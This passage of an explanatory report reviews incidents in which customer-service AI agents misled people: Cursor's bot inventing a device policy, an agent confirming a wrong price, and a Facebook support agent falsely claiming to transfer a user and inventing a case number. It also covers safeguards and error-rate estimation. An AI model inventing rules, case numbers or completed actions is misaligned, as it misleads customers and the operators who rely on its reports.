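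The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it. Its sales manager said that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the price the dealership would pay. The dealership's admission makes this case much better documented than the British one. If Giacomelli had been told that Quinn was software, he could have asked a person to confirm the figure before relying on it. He told CBC that he felt embarrassed and angry at having negotiated with a bot.

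### Invented rules and a fake case number

An agent can also deny customers something they already have. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program that helps people write software, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. eWeek reports that one of them emailed the company and an AI called "Sam" replied that Cursor was designed to work with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The company had no such policy.

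According to Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025), the user posted about the reply online, and others reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy," and apologised. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that he later said the company had refunded the user who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The real cause was a fault that affected people with slow connections.

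In his apology, Truell corrected the false statement, gave the true policy and announced a change, which was more useful than only expressing regret. But customers who had received similar emails and never read Reddit might have kept believing they needed a second subscription.

An apology from an agent can make matters worse. In 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap raised its price from $66 to $69.50 for 48 rolls, but a typing error in one customer's email gave the new price as $69.50 for 24 rolls, more than double the old price per roll (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*). When the customer questioned this, an AI agent writing as the "Customer Happiness Team" apologised for the unclear message and confirmed the wrong price. The apology suggested that somebody had looked into the complaint. The company confirmed the error, shut down the agent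 and sent a correction.

Mitchell also describes a support agent that falsely claimed to be transferring a user to a human. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes outdoor videos, needed to change the name on his Facebook page and spent days asking the AI support agent to pass him to a person. When he asked whether it was really transferring him, it said yes and gave him a case number. It answered "Yeah, kinda" when he then asked whether it had invented the number to satisfy him.

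That confession is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bennett's question suggested the answer, and a model that tends to agree with users might have said it invented the number even if the number was genuine. Only Facebook's records could show whether a case existed. Still, the exchange closely resembles the false referrals that Sadon and colleagues found in their tests.

### Who paid, and which limits would have helped

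| Case | Who bore the loss | Did the organisation honour the agent's words? | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend discounts, 2025 | The shop | Yes | A minimum price in the checkout |
| Chevrolet, 2023 | Nobody lost a car or its price | No | A check on prices in messages |
| British shop, 2026 | The customer lost the discount | No | A check on discounts in messages |
| BMW Toronto, 2026 | The dealership, about C$7,000 | Yes, after CBC called | Approval of the offer before sending |
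| Cursor, 2025 | Misinformed users, and the company if they cancelled | No, it withdrew the false rule | A check against the written policy |
| Who Gives A Crap, 2026 | One customer, until the correction | No, it restored the right price | A look-up in the price list |
| Facebook, 2026 | Bennett, who lost days | No human took over during the chats | Case numbers only from the ticket system |

A limit on transactions would have been enough only in Project Vend. In the other cases, the harm came from a message. The British shop already had a working limit, since its checkout rejected the discount code. But the chatbot had still promised the customer the discount, so the owner had to cancel an order and deal with a threat to sue.

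An organisation can extend the limit to the message by having ordinary software, rather than the model, supply the figures. To offer the guest a refund, the hotel's agent could write a sentence with a blank for the amount. The software would then look up the approved amount and fill in $100. If it found no approved amount, it would replace the sentence with a fixed one saying that a manager will decide. The same method works for case numbers, which the software would copy from the ticket system, and for rules, which it would quote from the written policy.

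This protects the guest only if the records are right. At BMW Toronto, software that filled in the price could have repeated the mistake if an employee had typed the loan balance into the wrong field. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the dealership had an effective safeguard because a human employee spotted the problem. But the employee saw the offer after Giacomelli did. If the software had held the offer until somebody approved it, he would have waited a little longer for a price and the dealership would have saved about $7,000.

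If a person had to approve every message, guests would wait much longer for answers. A hotel can require approval only for messages that state an amount, a rule or a completed action, and let the agent answer questions about breakfast on its own.

Publicity seems to have helped some customers more than any limit on the agent did. BMW Toronto reversed its decision after a national broadcaster called, and Cursor refunded the user whose complaint had spread online. The customer in *Moffatt* had a screenshot but no publicity during the dispute, and had to go to a tribunal. An organisation that wants to treat customers equally should decide in advance when it will honour a mistaken promise, and apply that rule whether or not a complaint attracts publicity.

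### Why these cases give no error rate

A hotel can't use these seven incidents to estimate how often its own agent will go wrong. An error rate needs the number of errors and the number of conversations, and news reports give neither. Refusals are also less likely to be reported, because few people share screenshots of them. Fullpath's chief executive estimated that several hundred dealers used its chatbots when the Tahoe story broke. He said that visitors had spent hours trying to trick the one in Watsonville and had mostly failed, and Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that it often refused. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the trick failed on the Ford chatbots its reporters tried.

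Public cases therefore overstate how often agents do something absurd. They probably understate how often agents mislead people in ordinary ways, because people can't report a false statement until someone notices it. The Cursor users had a fault to complain about and forums where they could compare experiences. The toilet-paper customer questioned a price that had more than doubled. If the agent had confirmed a price that was $2 too high, the customer might have paid it.

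Mistakes that favour the customer are also more likely to be discovered than mistakes that favour the organisation. Quinn's offer was $7,000 too high, which gave BMW Toronto a reason to check it. If the offer had been $7,000 too low, the dealership would have had no reason to call, and Giacomelli might have sold the car without ever learning what it was worth.

Project Vend avoids some of these problems because Anthropic observed the shop throughout and published embarrassing failures. But its reports recount only selected, memorable incidents, and its customers were colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to exploit the agent too. Such customers help Anthropic repair the agent because they find weaknesses faster than ordinary customers would, but their results can't be used to estimate how many ordinary customers an agent misleads.

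To estimate how often its agent makes false statements, an organisation has to draw chats at random, including ones nobody complained about, and compare what the agent wrote with its records. Suppose the hotel company checks 300 of its 10,000 monthly chats and finds no false statements. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen only about one time in twenty, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 misleading chats a month.
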